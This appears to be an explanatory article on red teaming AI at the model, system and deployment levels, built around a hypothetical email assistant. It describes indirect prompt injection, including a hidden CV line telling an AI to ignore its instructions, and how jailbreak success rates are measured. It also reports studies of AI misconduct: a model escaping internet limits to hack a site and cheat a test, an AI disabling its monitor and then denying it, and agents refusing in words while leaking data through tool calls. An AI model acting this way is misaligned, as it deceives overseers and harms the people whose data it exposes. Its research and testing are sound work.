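# Red Teaming AI Models, Systems and Deployments: How the Level of Testing Changes What Is Found

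## Models, systems and deployments as targets of red teaming

Red teaming means appointing people to act as an adversary, so that they find the weaknesses of a plan, an organisation or a machine before a real adversary does. In artificial intelligence, the term covers structured adversarial testing for harmful or unintended behaviour. Testers may target a trained model by itself, the software built around it, or that software in daily use with real people and data.

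The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a US government-funded research institute, the red team stood for the Soviet Union. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s at the latest. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency assigned teams to probe classified systems. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group that emulates an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture", which makes the target a whole organisation,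 including its defenders.

The meaning of red teaming narrowed with generative AI. In August 2023 thousands of people signed up at the hacker conference DEF CON to test eight language models, trying to get them to make arithmetic errors or reveal a fake credit card number. Jessica Ji, writing that autumn for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that such events had led people to associate AI red teaming with typing clever prompts, which is closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, still defines it broadly as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the practice "fuzzy" because its organisation is still taking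 shape. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, including which artefact is under evaluation.

### One email assistant, three targets

Suppose a firm installs an assistant that reads incoming email, answers the staff's questions about it, and writes and sends replies.

The lowest level is the **model**, a trained network that turns input text into output text. It consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model alone has no way to send anything. A tester at this level types requests and reads the answers. She might ask for an email that tricks an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice. If the model declines (a refusal), she tries again, framing the request as fiction or spreading it over several turns of conversation. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any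 measure against misuse or failure, whether developers train it into the model or add it around it.

Some failures are visible only when the model is tested alone. Suppose the model writes the fraudulent invoice email, but the finished assistant has a filter that deletes such drafts. Testers of the assistant see a blocked message and may never learn that the model failed to refuse. Another customer who buys the same model without the filter will be exposed to that failure. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) advises testing safeguards separately as well as together, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another.

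The **system** is the model together with everything the developer has connected to it. The email assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions that come before whatever the user types), a retriever that searches the mailbox, a tool for sending mail, filters and a user interface. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An affordance is something the AI can do in its setting, such as sending an email.

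A tester of the system can email the firm instead of using the chat window. If her email contains instructions and the assistant follows them, she has carried out an indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the AI to ignore its instructions and approve him. This can work because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

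In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. At the hardest level, the simulated user asked about a second-quarter budget. The attacker's email had to be among the ten that the retriever ranked most relevant, get past detectors of injected instructions, and make the assistant call its sending tool with a profit forecast taken from another email. A nontechnical message succeeded at an easier task. In it, "Nate" asked whether his friend had remembered to send a confirmation, said the boss was yelling, and promised pizza and beer.

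A leak of this kind can occur only at the level of the system or above. The bare model might well write out a command to send the forecast to a stranger, but with no mailbox to read and no tool to run the command, nothing leaves the building. (Microsoft had to issue a vulnerability notice in 2025 for an injection that arrived by email.)

The **deployment** is the system in use in a particular place. That setting includes employees with their own habits, a mailbox containing real contracts, permissions chosen by IT, perhaps a security team that watches the logs, and outsiders with reasons to attack. A tester might check which mailboxes the assistant can open, send forty variants of an attack over a month, and see whether anyone notices.

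The firm might require an employee to approve every outgoing message. If the drafts are harmless for weeks, by the second month she may be approving them unread, and the forecast would then go out under her name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny "automation bias". No test of the software could produce this failure, because the approval button works. Abdelnabi and colleagues fixed their simulated user's request in advance for each level, which was sensible for a contest, but such a user cannot grow careless. Deployment can also make an attack harder, for instance when staff notice a run of suspicious requests and ban the account behind them. Which level deserves the most effort is disputed.

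### Rival vocabularies

Writers on the subject use the same words for different things, and "system" causes the most trouble.

| What testers attack | Term used here | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Wang and colleagues | Majumdar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Model | AI model | Model | Micro level |
| The network with its prompt, tools, filters and interface | System | AI system | Product | Part of the macro level |
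| All of that in use, with users, staff and monitoring | Deployment | AI system in its "deployment environment" | System | Part of the macro level |

Wang and colleagues define a product as an application that developers offer through an interface to serve some use. Their "system" is the product together with its surroundings, including users, engineering staff and monitoring. When they call for system-level safety, they mean measures such as banning malicious users, which most other authors would place in the deployment. They also note that a product can be almost the same as a model, as when a company sells direct access to a video generator.

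Majumdar and colleagues divide red teaming differently, into a micro level that examines the model and a macro level that covers seven stages of the AI's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, a red team would ask the firm whether its mail needs an AI at all, and at retirement it would ask what happens to the logs that hold customers' letters. Neither question concerns something a tester can attack with a prompt. Majumdar and colleagues also add a "meta-level", which deals with risks that emerge from interactions between components, organisations and surroundings, and with coordinating the work at the other two levels.

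From here on, model, system and deployment mean what they do in the email example, whatever words a source uses. "Deployment" here means the system in its setting, although it can also mean the act of putting a system into use, as it does in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Threat models and access

A test at any level needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they want, and what knowledge, access and resources they have. A later CSET guide to red-teaming tools gives an example for a company assistant much like this one. The assistant can read, write and send email and can access private company data. The attackers want that data and know something about how the assistant works. Its weakness is that it may follow hidden instructions, which could expose the firm's finances or customer lists to the public or a rival. Possible defences are to have the assistant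 ignore malicious instructions and flag the sender to a human.

Writing this down establishes what is in scope, what counts as harm, and what the exercise will miss. The CSET guide points out that a tool for tricking such an assistant into emailing secrets is of little use for judging how likely the same assistant is to wreck the firm's infrastructure on its own while serving an employee who means no harm. Wang and colleagues also ask how many attackers there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep trying.

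Access is what a tester or attacker can reach. NIST names several forms of access, and three apply to the email assistant. An employee who types questions to it has query access. A stranger who emails the firm has resource control, meaning control of something the model will read, but may never see the reply. Anyone who can change the weights has model control. If the firm chose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, then model control is available to everyone, and anyone can retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests.

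NIST separates two easily confused attacks, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, by the access the attacker uses. In its usage, the AI's own user carries out a jailbreak through query access, while an indirect prompt injection comes through resource control, often from someone who has no account. An employee who jailbreaks an assistant gets what she asked for, but if her assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, she is the victim.

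The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of the tools. He also passes on the rule that while a language model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the firm's assistant would lose access to privileged tools whenever it opened a stranger's email. Two red teams, one testing the assistant with those tools and one without, would be testing different systems even if the model were the same.

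### What an attack success rate measures

Testers often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated scoring rule. This rate depends on the campaign as well as the target, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A red team that writes one jailbreak, sees it work and stops has a success rate of 100%. Had the team also tried 99 jailbreaks that failed, the rate would be 1%, even though the AI would have the same vulnerability.

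Repeated attempts can also raise the reported success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals met (such as "get a guide to building a phishing website"), and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail on one try and succeed on another. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tester makes one, the expected rate is 1%. If she makes 392 tries and counts the goal as met when any of them works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, because failed attempts lower a rate per attempt but not a rate per goal.

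The figure of 392 comes from a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The study's own method drew 392 responses per goal, while the rival drew one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the smaller 7B version 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the wording more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had found 31% for the same requests with a single try each. Settings and scoring differed somewhat between the two studies, so the gap is not exact, but it is too large to ignore when judging whether a new jailbreak beats the baseline.

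Scoring brings errors of its own. Most tests at scale rely on a judge, often another language model, to decide whether a response counts as a success. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to report is

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two AIs (α = 0.5). Against the first, the judge correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the reported success rate is 60%. Against the second, whose answers have a different style, it flags 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet its errors create a 14-point difference between two equally safe AIs. The list of goals can also mislead. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider forbids.

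For a system such as the email assistant, the tester must also decide which step an attack has to reach to count as a success. Contestants sent Abdelnabi and colleagues 208,095 distinct attack texts. About 29,000 made the assistant call its sending tool, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. The success rate is roughly 14%, or 1.4% if the attack must also evade the defences. Neither figure is the chance that a hostile email would succeed against a real firm, because the contestants attacked a mix of models and defences, knew roughly how the defences worked, and faced no penalty for failure.

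An attack success rate is most informative when reported with its target, its threat model, the number of tries per goal and the judge's error rates. The rate also depends on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out the most an AI can do through prompting, tools, scaffolds or further training. A low rate may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. A single success needs less accompanying information. If one email makes the assistant send out the forecast, the vulnerability exists, and its seriousness depends on what was in the forecast and who received it.

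## Arguments about which level to test

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no clear meaning until someone specifies a context, and that the model usually lacks the context it would need to answer it. They reject the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, on which many companies base their red teaming of models before release.

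### The missing-context argument

Their main example is a phishing email. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, or from the page behind a link, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model, which sees only harmless text. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing.

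The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a text does harm often depends on facts outside it, such as where a link leads.
2. The person who asks for the text chooses which of those facts the model sees.
3. For many tasks, therefore, a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. Refusing every request for such tasks would cost honest users too much.
5. Defences against misuse therefore belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

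Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way about biology and propaganda. They write that a would-be bioterrorist can already read online how to create a pathogen, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of his questions to a model would be about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist could use a model that never writes a falsehood by having it summarise real news stories accurately and then adding the misleading context himself.

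They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they treat copyrighted text that a model reproduces from memory the same way. They also limit the argument to misuse, from crime to cheating on homework, and expect it to hold less strongly for accidents, bias and prompt injection. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on its faulty legal or medical advice.

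Narayanan and Kapoor argue that red teamers who ask whether people can misuse a model will always find that they can. They would rather have red teamers give early warning of what attackers can newly do with the best models. For example, red teamers could test whether an AI can scan someone's social media profiles, write the phishing email, take over the account, copy out the data and hide its traces. To find out, they would have to build the strongest attack software they can. Developers have little reason to do that well, because a developer who discovers that its model can hack, and cannot prevent it, must then admit to releasing it knowingly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the work. They are wary of these too, because until recently much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups with a small number of funders, all in the effective altruism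 movement.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some of these points were important and others incorrect. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment. He writes that finding the best place for each takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either place do not help.

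The two essays answer somewhat different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask at which level anyone can settle whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks at which level a safety measure is worth adding. Both can be right, as a correction to the original essay shows. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent among their exceptions, but removed the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. They added that many developers block all nudes, that this is a worthwhile trade-off, and that developers can enforce it in the model, at least if the model is closed. So a measure in the model can be worth having even when the model lacks the information needed to determine whether a particular use is safe.

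That trade-off fits in one line. Suppose a model cannot tell harmful requests of some type from harmless ones and must treat them alike. Refusing them all is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the share of requests with a harmful purpose, H is the harm that refusing one of those prevents, and B is what an honest user loses when the model refuses. If one email request in 10,000 comes from a phisher, H would have to be about 10,000 times B. It is probably far smaller, since a phisher whom the model turns away can write the email himself. With nude images p may well be higher, and B is lower than it is for email.

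H is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. Much of the disagreement about biology is about how large H is. H is near zero if a model only repeats what a web search would find, but it could be enormous if the model can coach a novice through the laboratory work. In that case, even blocking some legitimate biology questions might be acceptable.

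H does not stay fixed either. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor rated the marginal risk of open models for automated discovery of software flaws as low. Two years later Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described an attacker who gave Claude vague, low-skill prompts and let it research exposed services, write the code to exploit them and harvest the data. According to the article, the same attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a user's own hardware. That comparison is a judgement, not a test result, but it makes the 2024 estimate look out of date.

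Developers have also looked for an alternative to complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's move from training a model to respond based on the user's apparent intent to training it based on the safety of its output. A model might answer a question about a virus in general terms and leave out the laboratory detail, whoever is asking. This addresses the missing-context argument when the danger lies in the details, but it doesn't help with the phishing email, which contains no harmful details.

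A defence placed outside the model can still lack the context needed to tell defenders from attackers. In 2026, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, an OpenAI model in a security test got around limits on its internet access and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to cheat on the test. When Hugging Face tried to use a commercial AI model to help with its defence, safety guardrails blocked the work, and an open-source Chinese model did it instead. A filter in front of the commercial model would have faced the same difficulty as the model, because a defender's questions about an intrusion look much like an attacker's.

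*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that most safety systems infer context from the text of the request, where an adversary can invent it. The paper proposes verifying the user instead, through an institutional affiliation or the kind of identity check that banks use. A red team could then test whether an impostor can pass the check, but only by testing the deployment.

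### The case for testing systems

Safety engineers have long assessed machines where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies this practice to AI. Engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. They then work back to the faults that could cause it, in the machine or in the people around it. The same humanoid robot poses different hazards in different buildings. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

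Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will go. The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one such part, a flat electric motor. A car might have one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, one for every wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

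Even so, the engineering argument leaves room for testing components. One standard method starts with the known faults of each part and works out their effect on the whole system. McDermid and colleagues would like AI companies' red teaming to supply a list of such faults, which the engineers of a self-driving car, for example, could then interpret for the roads their car will use. They also note that traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours, or fewer, whereas jailbreaks of language models succeed tens of times in a hundred. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a jailbreak can lead to. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, gives the example of an app that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Jailbreaking the app's model could do little damage there, but the same model might also be running in a product with access to a mailbox.

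What counts as a failure also varies between products. Wang and colleagues give the example of a violent scene, which may be fine from a model that helps novelists but wrong from one that teaches children mathematics. They want red teams to test each product against its safety specification, which states what the product should and should not do, and to assume attackers with realistic means. An attack that needs unlimited tries is unrealistic for someone who has only a chat window, because the company would ban them after a limited number of requests. They cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which examined the model and ignored the setting.

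Some safeguards, such as monitoring and banning users, exist only in a deployment. If a few users send most of the harmful requests, finding and banning them prevents most of the harm, even when the model answers their first few requests. Wang and colleagues therefore want red teams to attack the monitoring as well, by trying to finish a harmful task unnoticed. They accept that this approach suits harms that build up over many requests, since a ban comes too late if a single answer could be catastrophic.

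The proposal's weak point is that the company writes the specification. Wang and colleagues note that a company may profit from an AI that is fun and addictive but harms some vulnerable users. A red team that tested only against such a company's specification would pass the product. Wang and colleagues sensibly ask testers to look for harms beyond the specification as well, but the testers then need to get their idea of harm from somewhere other than the product.

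In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice in computer security, with its written rules of engagement and its procedures for disclosing flaws. They reason that attackers take the easiest way in, which may be through the AI, ordinary software or both. A red team is supposed to imitate attackers, and it fails to do so if it tests only the AI or only the software.

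The evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning a target for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The review covers only published work, and commercial teams that do both kinds of testing may not write papers about it. Still, the counts show that the two research communities rarely study the part of the system that the other tests.

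Sinha and colleagues also report the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so treating it as a cybersecurity problem would impose the wrong structure in a period of rapid change. They answer that attackers do not care about the distinction. That answer works well for the theft of company data, but less well for a chatbot that feeds a lonely user's delusions, where there is no attacker. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces the problem to the military and security origins of red teaming, which made harm look like something hostile actors inflict and drew attention away from the everyday vulnerabilities of different users. Sinha and colleagues include psychological harms among the risks of AI and advise bringing in psychologists, but imitating an adversary is not an obvious way to find those harms.

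Majumdar and colleagues argue for the broadest scope. In their view, a company that starts red teaming only after it has built something misunderstands what red teaming is for. They want a team to ask which of its own choices and omissions might make the AI fail in use. For the email assistant, a red team at the design stage might ask whether staff will come to rely on its drafts. At the data stage, it might look for groups of customers whose letters are rare in the training material. During maintenance, it would check whether the monitors raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. The argument for this breadth is that many failures begin with a decision that no later prompt will expose.

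But Majumdar and colleagues did not test their proposal, and its breadth makes some findings hard to judge. Testers can tell whether a jailbreak worked, but two teams could disagree indefinitely about whether a firm had good reasons for buying an assistant. Majumdar and colleagues concede that the work would need coordination across a whole organisation and tools that do not yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is partly random.

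### The case for testing models

*AI as systems, not just models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges readers to think about systems but acknowledges that evaluating every one is infeasible because people build and deploy new applications every day. If testers find a flaw in a model before release, the model's thousands of customers do not each have to discover it. Although Wang and colleagues emphasize products, they note that a jailbreak based on a general principle can make many products vulnerable at once.

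In engineering, a common mode failure occurs when several systems fail in the same way because they share a part. McDermid and colleagues warn that such failures could undermine safeguards that use AI. Suppose a firm's model wrongly accepts 10% of harmful requests and its filter also misses 10%. If the two err independently, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the firm built the filter from the same model, the two may miss the same requests, and then 10% get through. A test of the finished assistant would measure the combined rate, but it would not show that the shared model was the cause or that other firms with the same arrangement might have the same problem.

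The firm may also lack the means to test at all. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an analysis of open-weight models, quotes Meta as saying that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". A large bank is better placed to do this than a shop with one programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the model's developer has a good incentive to look for dangerous answers, because it can train the model not to give them and so avoid bad press.

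Users can often easily avoid safeguards that sit outside the model. *The safety penalty*, a blog post from Cisco Talos, a security company's research group, explains that defenders can avoid a provider's refusals by running a model on their own hardware or renting space from a hosting service that adds no refusals of its own. Attackers can do the same. Someone who tested only the original service, with its filters, would know little about the systems that either group runs.

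A company can fix a hosted service overnight, but as Sinha and colleagues point out, it cannot repair a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Tests before the weights are released are therefore the last chance to find a danger and withhold the model. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in an essay assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

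The argument from irreversibility calls for testing what an open-weight model can do with its safeguards off. It gives much less support to testing how often the model refuses. Wang and colleagues note that a little further training is usually enough to break such a model's safeguards. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about the risk it poses, which depends on what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

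Another reason to test the model is that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, so a tester can score them without knowing who will use the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few such cases. If a model could acquire harmful aims of its own in training, that would be another case, because the aims would be present in every system that used the model. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that no model is unsafe in itself, except in this case, which he calls exotic.

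The LessWrong post discusses tests that are hard to assign to a level. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave an AI a goal in its prompt and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In some runs the AI disabled the mechanism that was monitoring it, and denied knowledge of this when questioned. Critics objected that the model would not have done so without the prompt. The post replies that no model does anything without a prompt, and that the tests prove that systems with this behaviour can exist. Both points are right, but the testers supplied the goal, so the result does not show that the model's weights contained one.

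### When a model test limits the risk of later systems

To test a language model at all, someone must add a prompt and a rule for choosing each next word from the model's predictions, and those already make a minimal system. *AI as systems, not just models* describes the score that a developer publishes for a model m as roughly the best that any system built on it achieves:

reported score(m) ≈ max φ(s), over all systems s in S(m)

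Here φ(s) is the score of system s, and S(m) is the set of all systems that use the model. In practice developers try only some of these systems. Let T(m) be the ones they try, and let R(s) be the risk from system s for some particular harm. Then

max R(s) over T(m) ≤ max R(s) over S(m).

If one system in a model test produces a usable plan for an attack, the most dangerous system anyone could build with that model is therefore at least that dangerous. A reassuring result applies to later systems only if some tested system was at least as dangerous, for the harm in question, as all of them.

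Misuse of knowledge already in the model can meet this condition. Suppose testers are worried that a model might teach a novice to make a certain toxin. They obtain a version that does not refuse, have chemists write the prompts, and allow thousands of attempts with long reasoning. If the instructions are still wrong, a chat service that adds a filter and a strict system prompt to the same model will not produce better ones. The missing-context argument does not apply to this test, because it measures the model's knowledge and does not require the model to guess anyone's purpose.

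The limit no longer holds if a later system adds knowledge through a search tool, a library of scientific papers or further training on specialist data. Better prompting techniques, which may appear months after the test, can also break it. McDermid and colleagues doubt in general that anyone can show a model to be incapable of something while its inner workings remain so poorly understood. The testers have established only that a team with a certain level of skill failed with the means it had, so a cautious developer would leave a margin for more skilful people and repeat the test as methods improve.

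Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss the danger of combining it with other models. The LessWrong post describes 2024 work by Jones and colleagues in which a weak model without safeguards split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and a stronger, safeguarded model completed each one. A red team that tested only the stronger model's refusals would have found nothing wrong, while a team that switched off the refusals and measured what the model could do would have found most of the danger.

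Hidden instructions that arrive through a tool do not meet the condition. Testers who examine the email assistant's model in a chat window will count no successful injections, even with access to the weights and unlimited attempts, because no stranger's email can arrive there. They could paste a hostile email into the chat to see whether the model obeys it, which is a fair way to compare models. If the model obeys one such email in a thousand, a system that can only summarise mail will occasionally produce a bad summary. If the system can also send mail, an attacker who sends it 1,000 such emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one works, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices.

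*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends testing for attacks of this kind in environments that include tool calls, defences and attackers who adapt. It also describes a "shadow mode", in which an agent runs on real inputs while its operators block every action with outside effects. The firm could run its assistant this way on a month of real mail and check what it would have sent. However, blocked messages get no reply, so shadow mode does not show what an attacker would have done next.

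Some harms arise only when an agent combines tools. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent may safely create and save a sensitive image, and its email tool has many safe uses, but emailing the image to certain people is harmful. Testing each ability separately would miss this harm. Such combinations are harder to foresee when several agents work together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming particularly difficult in multi-agent settings and warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled conditions can often fail in complex ones.

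Hacking lies between the toxin and the hostile email, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the model but an attacker also needs to run code, read the error messages and try again. A test in a chat window will probably underestimate what the model can do with tools for these steps, and experiments that run one model both as a chatbot and as an agent have measured such gaps. Testers who give the model the best available tools and scaffold come closer to finding its true limit, but their result holds only until someone builds a better scaffold. The attack software that Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to build for early warning is a test of this sort, since finding out how dangerous the model is requires a whole system.

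## Experiments that test the same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Testing the same model weights once as a chatbot and once with tools can show what a chat test misses. Several groups have made this comparison since 2024. Most of them studied misuse by users who ask for something harmful, and counted how often the model refused or went ahead. In most of these comparisons, the model refused less often when it had tools. The difference ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, but some studies also reworded the requests when they added the tools.

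### A browser instead of a chat window

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduces BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for an AI that operates a web browser. In 47 of the tasks, the agent writes and spreads harmful text, such as a defamatory post about a politician. The other 53 involve a harmful series of actions, such as repeatedly clicking on an advertisement to commit fraud. The researchers ran most of the tasks on 40 imitation websites, including versions of Gmail and Twitter. The rest needed the real internet or borrowed test sites, and the researchers watched those runs so they could step in.

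Each browser task had a chat version. In one, the chat version asked the model to write a blackmail message, and the browser version asked it to write one and send it to a particular address. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 behaviours in chat and 74 as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67 as an agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed much less, attempting 11 and 10 as agents, and Kumar and colleagues found the smallest drop in refusals in these two. With hand-written jailbreaks, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 behaviours, and the o1-preview agent attempted 63, up from 13.

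These figures count attempts, so an agent that tried to break into an account and failed still scored as harmful. GPT-4o was also the judge for most tasks. When the researchers checked its verdicts by hand, they found errors in both directions, but not enough, in their view, to change the main result. They also found in the logs that some agents wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" several times in a row and then went on filling in the form.

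Kumar and colleagues tested which part of the agent was responsible. They put about 25,000 tokens of HTML from a Wikipedia page before the chat requests, to imitate the long inputs a browser agent receives, and only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. They also gave the models the browser wording of the tasks and dummy tools for actions such as sending email, but without the browser agent's scaffold, and the models resisted about as well as they had in chat. So neither the new wording nor a list of tools was enough to produce GPT-4o's jump from 12 to 74. The researchers suspected that safety training had covered chat and simple tool calls but not the combination of tools with long observations and a history of past actions.

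Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### Refusing in words while acting

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. The models worked in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and law, with four or five mock tools in each. A simulated user tried to get protected data out of them, usually with a known type of jailbreak. The study used fixed rules, rather than a judge model, to determine whether a tool call was forbidden.

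The GAP benchmark compares what a model writes with what it does in the same run. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model makes a forbidden tool call but refuses the request in its final message. Every run includes tools, so the benchmark does not compare chat with tool use, although later papers cite it as doing so.

The system prompt strongly affected how often models avoided forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira compared three prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that urged it to call tools proactively. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with the cautious one and 16% with the one that encouraged tool use, a range of 57 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the narrowest range, 21 points, with rates of 80%, 95% and 74% for the same three prompts in that order. A red team that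 tests GPT-5.2 with a cautious prompt would therefore learn little about how it behaves in a customer's product whose prompt encourages tool use.

Even with the cautious prompt, 219 GAP cases remained, spread across all six models. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs where it refused in words. In some runs it wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while passing the real values, such as social security numbers, to a tool. In one Claude run, the model identified the jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It still requested four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would block the request if the user lacked permission, and in that run the controls did block it.

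In a GAP case, the user may not have received any data. The tool calls come before the final message, so a model may have looked up a record and then refused to share its contents. The mock tools also lacked the access checks of a real hospital or bank and returned everything to anyone. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore separately counted the runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's answer. This happened in 46% of GPT-5.2's runs with the neutral prompt.

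Claude's lead needs a similar qualification because the model called no tool in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. When only runs with at least one tool call are counted, the six models' safe rates range from 11% to 24%, compared with 21% to 80% across all runs. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is not better at telling forbidden calls from permitted ones. However, a model that recognises a bad request should make no call, so this correction excludes the runs in which a model did best. A tester also needs to know how often the model uses tools for harmless requests, to distinguish caution from a general reluctance to use them.

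The benchmark also included runs in which software blocked forbidden calls. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they tried, although an effect smaller than about 10 points could have gone undetected. If the benchmark had counted only leaks, the blocker's effect would have looked like better behavior by the models.

### Matched requests with and without tools

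*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to follow individual requests from chat to tool use. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and form 768 matched triples. Each triple contains one underlying request in three forms: as plain chat, as an ordinary request to a model with tools, and as a tool-use request with added pressure or a jailbreak-style framing. The underlying request is harmful in half of the triples and harmless in the rest.

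The agent is about as simple as possible. The model has five tools for its field, such as one that places trades or one that changes a student's grade, and it can answer in words, call a tool, or do both. It has no memory or planning software, and nothing executes its tool calls.

Each of the twenty tools has its own rule for determining whether a call is unsafe. The rule is a short program that checks the tool's name and the values the model filled in. A call is unsafe if, for example, it requests protected health information, leaves out a required approval or sends data to an unapproved outsider. False alarms are rare: the rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the harmless runs, depending on the model. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, classified each chat answer as a refusal or not, and it agreed with a second model on 97% of a sample.

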